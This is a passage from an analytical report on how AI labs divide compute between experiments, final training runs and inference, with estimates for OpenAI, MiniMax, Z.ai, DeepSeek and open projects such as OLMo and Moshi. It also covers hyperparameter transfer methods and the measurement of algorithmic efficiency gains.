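| MiniMax | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 7.1 |

"Experiments" here means everything other than final runs. Denain and Wu say the error bars are wide for each company. They left out models that companies served to customers but did not release publicly, but they expect this to matter little because such models were probably small additions to ones already on the list.

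MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax disclosed too little to estimate the model's training compute precisely, so Denain and Wu put its cost at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The median is about 40% of the cost of all MiniMax's final runs, a share they think is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would take 12.2% of R&D compute, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai.

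That lower figure is too low, as Denain and Wu note, because it removes Hailuo's final run but keeps the experiments that led to it. If a third of MiniMax's R&D compute went to Hailuo, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of the compute for everything else. So MiniMax may do less experimenting per final run than OpenAI, or the difference may come from one expensive video model.

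Denain and Wu also seem to misstate MiniMax's total spending, though they probably used the right total to calculate the 22.6% share. They give spending from October 2024 to September 2025 as $141 million. MiniMax's prospectus gives $140.6 million for calendar 2024, $103.1 million for the first nine months of that year and $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax therefore spent $37.5 million in the last quarter of 2024 and about $180 million over the full twelve months. If Denain and Wu divided by $141 million, the correct share is about 18%. However, removing an $18 million model lowered their share by 10.4 percentage points, which implies a total of about $173 million. Medians from a simulation don't subtract exactly, but this is much closer to $180 million than to $141 million.

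Z.ai's total raises a similar doubt. Denain and Wu give $216 million for July 2024 to June 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown gives $183 million for January to June 2025 alone, which would leave only $33 million for the last six months of 2024. Perhaps the $216 million is also a calendar-year figure. Leasing may explain some of the gap too. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's legal name, says that in 2024 the company mainly leased its computing equipment and booked the cost as capital expenditure, while in 2025 it mostly paid for computing as a service. Denain and Wu acknowledge that they could count only the service fees. Capital expenditure in 2024 was 462 million yuan ($64 million). If half of that was spent on research chips in the second half of the year, final runs took about 11% of Z.ai's R&D compute instead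 of 12.3%.

None of these corrections would bring final runs up to half of R&D compute. Even with Hailuo 02 at the top of its range, final runs would make up about 41% of MiniMax's R&D compute. In a later essay, Epoch AI takes the Chinese companies' heavy spending on experiments as evidence that followers can't avoid this spending just by copying the leaders.

### The full ratio of discovery to deployment

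Counting final training runs as deployment instead of R&D gives the ratio of discovery compute to all deployment compute. For OpenAI in 2024, that ratio is ($5.0 billion − $0.48 billion) ÷ ($0.48 billion + $1.8 billion), or about 2.

No source publishes this ratio for the three companies, so the figures below are calculated from published estimates, which don't all cover the same period. Epoch AI's inference figures cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai, so the table shows them scaled up to a year. The third row is not scaled because all its figures come from MiniMax's own accounts for the same four quarters. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

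| Company | R&D compute | Final runs | Inference | Discovery ÷ deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 480 | 1,800 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax, published total | 141 | 32 | 51 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 180 | 41 | 46 | 1.6 |
| Z.ai, published total | 216 | 27 | 18 | 4.2 |

The third row is the better estimate for MiniMax. The inference figure in that row is the sum of the $38 million for the first nine months of 2025 and nearly all of the $7.9 million MiniMax recorded as cost of sales in the last quarter of 2024.

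For Z.ai, doubling a half-year of inference is a fair approximation. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports revenue of 190 million yuan from its cloud service in 2025 and a gross profit of 36 million, so the service cost about 154 million yuan, or $21 million, to run. Using that instead of the doubled figure of $18 million gives a ratio of 3.9. But almost three quarters of Z.ai's revenue that year came from models installed on customers' own computers or private clouds. Those customers supply the chips for that inference, so the ratio reflects how Z.ai divides its own chips more than how much the world uses its models.

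Adding 25% to OpenAI's compute to account for the inference that Microsoft hosted would lower the 2024 ratio from 2.0 to 1.1, but OpenAI couldn't have moved those chips to experiments. At a ratio of 2, experiments have two thirds of the compute, so OpenAI could have increased its experiment compute by only half, even if it had stopped training products and serving customers.

Estimates for years after 2024 require a guess about the share of R&D compute used for final runs. Epoch AI still cites the 2024 estimate when describing OpenAI's split. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion each on R&D compute and inference. If final runs again took 10% of R&D compute, its ratio of discovery to deployment was about 0.8. If they took 20%, it was about 0.7. Anthropic's 2025 ratio would be 1.2 or 0.9 under the same two assumptions. Once a lab has many customers, an error in the share of final runs matters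 less than an error in inference spending, because inference is much larger than final runs. The 2024 ratio of 2 is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's current split, even if the lab still uses as much compute on experiments relative to final runs.

### Why the ratio is lower in FLOP

All these ratios are in dollars. The ratio of experiments to final runs is lower in FLOP because, as Denain and Wu pointed out, experiments waste more chip time. If experiments ran at 20% utilization and final runs at 40%, as assumed for the invented lab, OpenAI's ratio would fall from 9.4 to 4.7.

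The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how much work went into making the final run efficient. Engineers wrote their own code for moving data between machines, arranged the training so that most of this movement happened while the chips were calculating, and built a system for training with 8-bit numbers. They also never had to go back to an earlier version of the model because of a failure. This effort makes sense for a run of 2.7 million chip-hours, but not for an experiment that takes an afternoon and tests an idea the researchers will probably drop. Some of the tools do carry over to later experiments.

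Converting from dollars to FLOP can lower or raise the full ratio of discovery to deployment. With the same utilization for experiments and final runs, OpenAI's ratio of 2.0 in dollars becomes 1.6 in FLOP if inference runs at 20% utilization, and 2.4 if it runs at 10%.

### What headline training costs leave out

Press reports often quote the price of one final run as if it were the cost of developing the model. The best-known example is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down as follows, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

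| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576m |

DeepSeek stated that the table covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The post-training figure is small partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training cost is not in the table.

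The cluster's size gives a rough estimate of the missing amount. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the full training would have occupied them for about 57 days, or 16% of a year. Renting them for the whole year at $2 an hour would have cost $36 million. If experiments filled the remaining time, DeepSeek's split would resemble those of the three companies above. The final run's true share could be lower, since DeepSeek may have had other chips, or higher if the cluster often stood idle.

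The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run is more fairly compared with that of GPT-4o's final run, which was around $44 million on the assumptions used earlier, or about eight times as much. Comparing it with OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute makes OpenAI look 900 times as wasteful, because the $5 billion includes all of OpenAI's experiments and every model it trained that year.

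MiniMax said it spent even less, just $534,700, on renting computing resources to train its M1 model (Fortune, 2025). That is nearly 200 times less than an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4o, or about 80 times less if GPT-4o cost $44 million. But the M1 figure leaves out most of MiniMax's spending on training and experiments. The company's accounts show that it spent $142 million on cloud services for these purposes in the first nine months of 2025, 266 times the M1 figure.

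After reports that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model for $4.6 million, its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number wasn't official. He said the cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

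## Counting the experiments behind one model

Subtracting final runs from R&D spending gives a lab's experiment compute as one lump. Another way to estimate it is to start from a single model, list the experiments that led to it, and add up their sizes as fractions of the final run:

overhead = sum over all experiments of (compute of the experiment ÷ compute of the final run)

Suppose a team makes 223 runs before the final one:

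| Number of runs | Size of each, relative to the final run | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
| Total | | 70% |

An overhead of 70% means that experiments used 70% as much compute as the final runs, or 41% of the total (0.7 ÷ 1.7). Writers often confuse these two measures, and the difference is large. An overhead of 50%, for example, is a third of the total.

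The three biggest runs in this example use 43% of the experiment compute. Leaving out one of them lowers the overhead by ten percentage points, while leaving out 50 of the smallest lowers it by five, so it's best to look for the large experiments first. The logs of the Moshi speech project show a similar concentration. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports that 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, while the 42% of runs that used less than one chip-day each accounted for very little of it.

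The compute for a run follows the 6 × P × D rule. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, takes 1% of the compute. For a 0.1% run, both the parameters and the data must shrink by a factor of about 32. These fractions are in FLOP. At the utilization assumed earlier (20% for experiments and 40% for final runs), an overhead of 70% in FLOP would be 140% in chip-hours.

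### What each kind of experiment costs

In the simplest hyperparameter search, a grid search, the team picks several values for each setting and trains one model for every combination. Eight learning rates and eight batch sizes (the amount of data the model processes between updates) make 64 runs. Together these add 6.4% to the compute of the final run if each uses 0.1% as much compute as that run, and 64% if each uses 1%. A third setting with eight values would bring the total to 512 runs. In a random search, the team fixes the number of runs and draws every setting at random for each one. Adding a setting then doesn't multiply the number of runs, and every run tries a new value of whichever setting turns out to matter.

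A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. To fit one, researchers train a ladder of models at increasing sizes. Eight runs at each of 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the final run's compute would together use about 11.5% as much compute as the final run, and the eight largest alone would use 8%. The best-known ladder dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, and used the result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Other labs could then use the finding without training a ladder themselves. But many labs now train small models on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because small models take less compute to run. They need their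 own ladders to plan that training.

Ablations test changes one at a time, so testing ten changes takes eleven runs, including one with all ten in place. Random variation between runs can hide a small effect, so a team may do each run three times, for a total of 33. If each uses 1% as much compute as the final run, together they add 33% to the final run's compute. Ablations have to be fairly large to be informative. Moshi's developers made only 80 ablation runs, but 13 of them took more than a chip-year each.

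A rehearsal tests the complete recipe near full scale to catch problems that don't show up in small models. One rehearsal using 30% of the final run's compute takes as much compute as 300 runs using 0.1% each. Labs can get further use from some of this compute by releasing the rehearsal model as the smaller member of a model family, in which case it counts as a final run here.

Most failed runs use little compute before the team stops them, because they fail early or are small tests. In the Moshi project, only four of the 1,472 failed runs used more than a chip-year. Failed runs and ablations each took about a tenth of development compute, but there were far fewer ablations, so the average ablation used roughly 18 times as much compute as the average failed run. A failure in the final run can waste much more. Restarting from scratch after 30% of training adds 30% of the final run's compute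 to the total.

### Copying settings from a small model

Tuning a large model directly takes a lot of compute, so engineers would like to tune a small stand-in, called a proxy, and copy its settings. This works badly in an ordinary network. Each unit sums signals from all the units in the previous layer. A training step shifts those signals in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce each other instead of cancelling out, and their total grows with the layer's width. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one unstable. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

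The paper's solution is a set of scaling rules called μP (maximal update parametrization). The rules adjust the starting weights and learning rate of each type of layer according to its width, so that a training step changes the signals by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to width. In a procedure the paper calls μTransfer, the engineers tune one base learning rate on the proxy and use the rules to calculate the rates for the large model.

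Its main test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, and a proxy with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. Because the large model was 16 times wider, its hidden layers trained at a sixteenth of the proxy's learning rate under μP. A random search on the proxy used 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model, which then did better than the original GPT-3 of that size on most of the tests reported. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the new model also used more precise arithmetic and a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates words to each other).

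The compute saved depends on how much larger the final model is than the proxy. For BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model, the same paper reports trying 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy. Each run used little compute, but together they used about as much as pre-training BERT-large once, an overhead of about 100%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, applied the method to a much larger model, with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. They planned to train it on 10 trillion tokens. Their search had four steps:

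1. Use μP to make learning rates comparable between the proxy and the full model.
2. Train the proxy, which has 3.3 billion active parameters, five times on about 500 billion tokens, with a different learning rate each time.
3. At regular points in training, fit a curve to the five results and read off the best learning rate.
4. Plot how that best rate changes as the number of tokens grows, and extend the line to 10 trillion tokens.

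The third step saves a lot of compute. Averaging a model's recent weights shows roughly how good the model would be if training ended at that point, so each run provides results for many training lengths.

Kim and colleagues put the full model's training at 98 times the compute of all the proxy runs together, so the search would have added about 1%. But applying the 6 × P × D rule to their model sizes gives about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the full run and about 5 × 10²² for the five proxy runs, which is a ratio of about 20 and an overhead of about 5%. The published 98 is close to the ratio between the full run and a single proxy run. Searching over model size as well would have multiplied the search's compute by 4.7, raising the overhead to about 23%.

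Nobody can check directly whether the chosen learning rate was the best, because that would require training the full model several times. Kim and colleagues point to smooth training and good test scores, which show the rate was acceptable. They also left the batch size out of the search and set it to suit the hardware.

### When copied settings fail

*Tensor Programs V* lists settings that don't carry over, mainly those that stop a model from memorizing its training data. Their right strength depends on the amount of data as well as model size. Settings also may not carry over to different data or a different task, so a lab that changes its data mix may have to tune them again.

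Training length is a harder problem because final runs are much longer than proxy runs. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate shifted when they changed the batch size or the number of tokens, even with μP. They added rules for both, including one that lowers the learning rate with the square root of the training length. With these rules, settings from a 50-million-parameter model worked on a run with about 600 times as much compute.

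The square root may be too strong a correction. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) supports a cube root instead and notes that the field has no well-tested theory of the right scaling. For a final run 20 times as long as the proxy run, the square root divides the learning rate by 4.5 and the cube root by 2.7. A lab that doesn't know which to use must do longer runs to find out.

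Careful tuning can also help less as models get larger. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for different parts of the network. On the small model, a single set of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. On the large model, separate settings sped up training by a factor of only 1.32.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares μTransfer with the simpler approach of training ordinary models of several sizes and fitting a formula for the best learning rate. The formula gave better results on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Fitting the formula took 28 runs, one for each combination of four model sizes and seven learning rates, and each run used about 120 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to total parameters, those runs used about 90%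 as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model. Using that much compute makes sense only if the lab reuses the formula for larger models.

There is also some doubt about why μP works when it does. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, training stays similar across widths mainly because of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. A team that copies the learning rate but handles weight decay differently could therefore lose the benefit.

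### Step Law

In *Predictable Scale*, the largest public hyperparameter study, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) searched for such a formula by brute force, training 3,700 language models from scratch on about 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly a million chip-hours on H800s and cost over $1 million. That is about 36% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's official training on the same type of chip.

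Li and colleagues combined eight learning rates with eight batch sizes and searched this grid for 18 models. The models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. Many of the other runs tested whether the results held for networks of a different shape, for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and for other mixes of data. The best settings followed two formulas, which they named Step Law:

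learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert words into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out when fitting the formulas and trained 120 models on it with different settings. The formulas' settings gave an error within 0.09% of the lowest they found. A lab that tuned this model by training all 120 versions would have an overhead of about 12,000%, which the formulas avoid because they need no further runs. The settings also don't need to be exact, because error changes little near the best ones.

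Step Law is less reliable outside the range of models it was fitted on. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested it on models with 250,000 to 2 million parameters and found that its predicted learning rates were typically about four times too high. The error shrank as the models grew, from a factor of 5.0 for the smallest to 3.3 for the largest. These models are too small to matter in practice, but frontier models are much further above Step Law's range than these are below it.

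The formula also differs from others on the effect of more data. With ten times as much data, the best learning rate doubles under Step Law but falls by more than half under the formula of Zhou and colleagues. Both could be right for their own setups, since Li and colleagues let the batch size grow with the data while Zhou and colleagues kept it fixed. They also used different schedules for changing the learning rate during training. A lab with its own way of training therefore can't just look up its settings and would have to run at least a few checks.

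### Reinforcement-learning trials

Reinforcement learning needs larger trials than pre-training, relative to the final run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips looking for a recipe that keeps improving as compute grows. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems:

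| Type of run | Chip-hours each | Share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| First trials of single design choices | 3,500 to 4,000 | about 4% |
| Combined recipe with one choice reversed | 16,000 | 16% |
| Largest run of the final recipe | 100,000 | 100% |

The other work used about three times as much compute as the largest run if the total of 400,000 hours includes that run, and about four times as much if it doesn't. Six runs with one choice reversed would already use almost as much compute as the largest run.

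Khatri and colleagues needed big trials because short ones can favour the wrong method. They describe the share of problems a model solves with this curve:

share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% but needs 6,000 hours to reach half its gain. After 4,000 hours, the first method solves 40% and the second 36%, but after 100,000 hours, the first solves 49% and the second 59%.

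In the experiments, smaller batches sometimes looked better early on and then fell behind. Some design choices made training unstable beyond about 4,000 hours, which shorter trials would have missed. Khatri and colleagues also trained the final recipe three times to measure random variation. The ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way, so if two methods differ by less than that, the difference could be luck.

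The curve did save some compute. It predicted the remaining progress well when fitted to the first 8,000 hours of the 16,000-hour runs and the first 50,000 hours of the largest run. A lab could therefore stop a weak trial halfway. That would halve the trial's compute, whereas a pre-training proxy can use less than a hundredth of the final run's compute.

### Developers who publish the whole bill

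A few developers have published the compute behind a whole project. An early case is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022 by a large international collaboration. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that final training caused 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computing, and that intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work caused the other 63%. The ratio of experiments to final training was therefore about 1.7. The paper also cites Meta's estimate that experiments roughly doubled the carbon footprint of OPT, a similar model, which makes OPT's ratio about 1.

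The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models together with their data and code, has kept more detailed accounts. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 813 development runs behind Ai2's OLMo models. These runs used 680,000 chip-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, an overhead of 50% on the 913 megawatt-hours used by the final runs. The overhead in chip-hours was about 70%, partly because the development runs used less energy per chip-hour. The chip-hour total may also leave out one final run that Ai2 did on another organization's supercomputer.

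The figures for Ai2's 13-billion-parameter model fit the formula at the start of this section. Ai2 made 156 development runs at that size, which together used 116 megawatt-hours, compared with 230 for the final run. The average experiment used about 0.32% as much energy as the final run, and 156 × 0.32% gives an overhead of about 50%.

The accounts classify six models as final runs, although Ai2 trained them for internal experiments and never released them. This report counts them as discovery instead, which shifts 84 megawatt-hours out of final runs and raises the overhead for the whole OLMo series from 50% to 66%.

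Ai2's next generation took far more experimenting. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that the Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million chip-hours, of which development took 82.2%. That is a ratio of 4.6. They also break it down by stage, in thousands of chip-hours:

| Stage | Development | Final runs | Development ÷ final |
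|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,790 | 1,285 | 2.2 |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixes | 2,419 | 62 | 39 |
| Training on example answers | 278 | 21 | 13 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 65 | 2 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297 | 115 | 11 |
| Total | 6,850 | 1,485 | 4.6 |

The later stages have high ratios because their final runs are short, but each stage needs its own choices of data and settings. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since 2025 to these added stages, but the stages explain only part of it. Pre-training alone had a ratio of 2.2, about three times the chip-hour ratio for the whole earlier project. They also understate the increase by describing the earlier 50% as a share of total compute, when it was an overhead. The comparable share rose from about 33% by energy, or 41% by chip-hours, to 82%.

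Two changes to what counts as discovery would raise Olmo 3's ratio further. The 82.2% share leaves out the work of generating synthetic data that Ai2 did on a different type of chip. Counting that work as discovery, with carbon emissions as the common unit, gives 84%. If Ai2 had kept the 7-billion-parameter models internal, as a rehearsal for the larger ones, the same computing would have given a ratio of 5.8 in chip-hours instead of 4.6.

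The other fully logged project of 2026, Moshi, had an even higher ratio:

| Project | Unit | Experiments ÷ final runs | Experiments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2022 | Carbon | about 1 | about 50% |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Carbon | 1.7 | 63% |
| OLMo series, 2025 | Energy | 0.5 | 33% |
| Olmo 3, 2026 | Chip-hours | 4.6 | 82% |
| Moshi, 2026 | Compute | over 24 | over 96% |

Moshi may be a poor guide to chatbots. Its developers were working out a new design for a model that listens and speaks at the same time, so they had more to discover than a team improving an established kind of model.

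### Why the older open projects look cheaper

The company accounts imply that experiments take 77% to 90% of R&D compute. The shares for OPT, BLOOM and the first OLMo models were all lower, probably for several reasons, but Olmo 3's is within that range and Moshi's is above it. So it's no longer true that open developers in general spend a smaller share on experiments.

The main difference is that the early OLMo work had fewer stages to develop. It concentrated on pre-training, where final runs are large compared with the experiments before them. By the time of the 2024 and 2025 estimates, companies were already spending heavily on reinforcement learning and other post-training.

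The two methods also count different things. A project's tally includes only the experiments that someone connected to a released model. A company estimate counts everything except the final runs as experiments, including abandoned projects, safety research and idle chips. If Ai2 had spent another 2 million chip-hours on work that never led to a release, counting them would raise Olmo 3's discovery share from 82% to 86%. The close match between Olmo 3 and the companies could therefore be partly a coincidence.

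Open developers can also start from other people's published recipes. BLOOM and OLMo both used a standard type of network, and anyone can now use Step Law or μP without repeating the research behind them. Frontier companies can use these too, but they have to find out for themselves what works at model sizes for which nobody has published results. This reason probably matters less than the other two, since Ai2 had even more published work to draw on for Olmo 3 and still ran far more experiments.

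Hyperparameter tuning on small models can't account for ratios as high as OpenAI's 9.4. For the larger models, the searches by Kim and colleagues and in *Tensor Programs V* used 5% to 7% as much compute as the final run. A hypothetical mix that reaches 9.4 is 1,500 runs at 0.1% of the final run's compute, 190 at 1%, 40 at 10%, and two full-size models that the company never released. The 42 largest runs would contribute 6 of the 9.4, and the 1,500 smallest only 1.5. Unless OpenAI ran many thousands of small experiments, most of its experiment compute in 2024 must have gone to fairly large runs or to work unrelated to the models it released.

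## Measuring what the experiments bought

The usual measure of what a lab's experiments achieve is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. To measure how fast efficiency is rising, a researcher picks a level, such as a test score, finds the least training compute that reached it in each year, and divides the earlier figure by the later one. If a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, efficiency rose fivefold. A lab can use that gain to train an equally capable model with a fifth of the compute, or a better model with the same compute.

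Some writers give the pace as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. The conversion is:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Chan and colleagues, for example, use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which gives about a 6.3-fold gain per year (2^2.67). A doubling time of 8 months gives only a 2.8-fold gain per year. Over three years, the gains are 256-fold and 23-fold, respectively.

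### How fast efficiency has risen

The simplest method is to plot the training compute of models that reached a given level of performance against their release dates and fit a line. With few models, this can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

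Other estimates fit a statistical model to many AI models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for hundreds of language models and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that annual factor. The method assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. But if the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, it's hard to tell which of the two made their models better. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

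Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed a different problem, which is that models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark (a standard test), so no single test covers many years. Their method had four steps:

1. Put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its score follows an S-shaped curve above and below that point.
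2. Compare models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. This shows how much capability extra compute brings.
3. Subtract the effect of compute from every model's capability. The remainder, b, measures the quality of its software.
4. Measure how fast b rises among the most capable models, and convert the increase back into compute.

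Capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures the contribution of software. The three families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. Better software therefore had the same effect each year as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so software accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement and larger training runs for the rest. But k is uncertain, and a small error in it changes the yearly gain a lot. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and from the Llama 3.1 models alone, 20 times. Tracking the models with the best software, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9 times.

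For the newest estimate, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found a gain of only 1.57 times a year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range given | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
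| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Linked benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Retraining old recipes | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 18 months |

The narrow range in the last row covers only random variation in that experiment. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, left out post-training, and expected to miss gains that appear only in larger models, so their result is compatible with a much higher rate at the frontier. It's also the only estimate in the table that doesn't rely on guesses about how companies trained their models.

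### Cheaper training and cheaper use

The price of using a model of a given capability has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of matching an earlier leading model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and in December 2024 Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Between those two models, the price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 27 a year. Epoch AI's figure of 40 comes from a trend line that also includes models released in between. The fastest falls were all in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

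Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in prices. Chips also get cheaper, and companies accept lower margins when competitors appear. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* shows that prices fell much more slowly among models with open licences than among all models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used open models to control for competition and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining algorithmic gain was about 3 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which attributes most of it to distillation.

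Studies of list prices don't measure the price of a fixed level of capability, because the models for sale keep improving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. A flagship model that does more than last year's at the same price is still a gain in efficiency.

The price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes. METR (2026) describes using the least spending needed to reach a fixed score, which includes both. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that o4-mini took 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December.

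Gains in training efficiency and inference efficiency can conflict. When a lab trains a small model on extra data to save compute on inference, its training efficiency appears to fall, although the decision may have been a good one.

### Why much of the gain depends on scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind today's language models. They then swapped one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well.

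| Part | Change tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps signals in a steady range | Before each attention step instead of after | 1.87 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of words | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which shapes each unit's output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
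| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the gains from parts tested separately. They suggest that an old part works worse in a modern network than in its original one, much as a Model T engine would in a modern car, which would make separate tests exaggerate what each part contributed.

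Some inventions were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These were a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token (mixture of experts), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

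To look for the missing gain, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly easy level of text prediction and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is compute. A Transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with compute C by using compute proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72. This advantage grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

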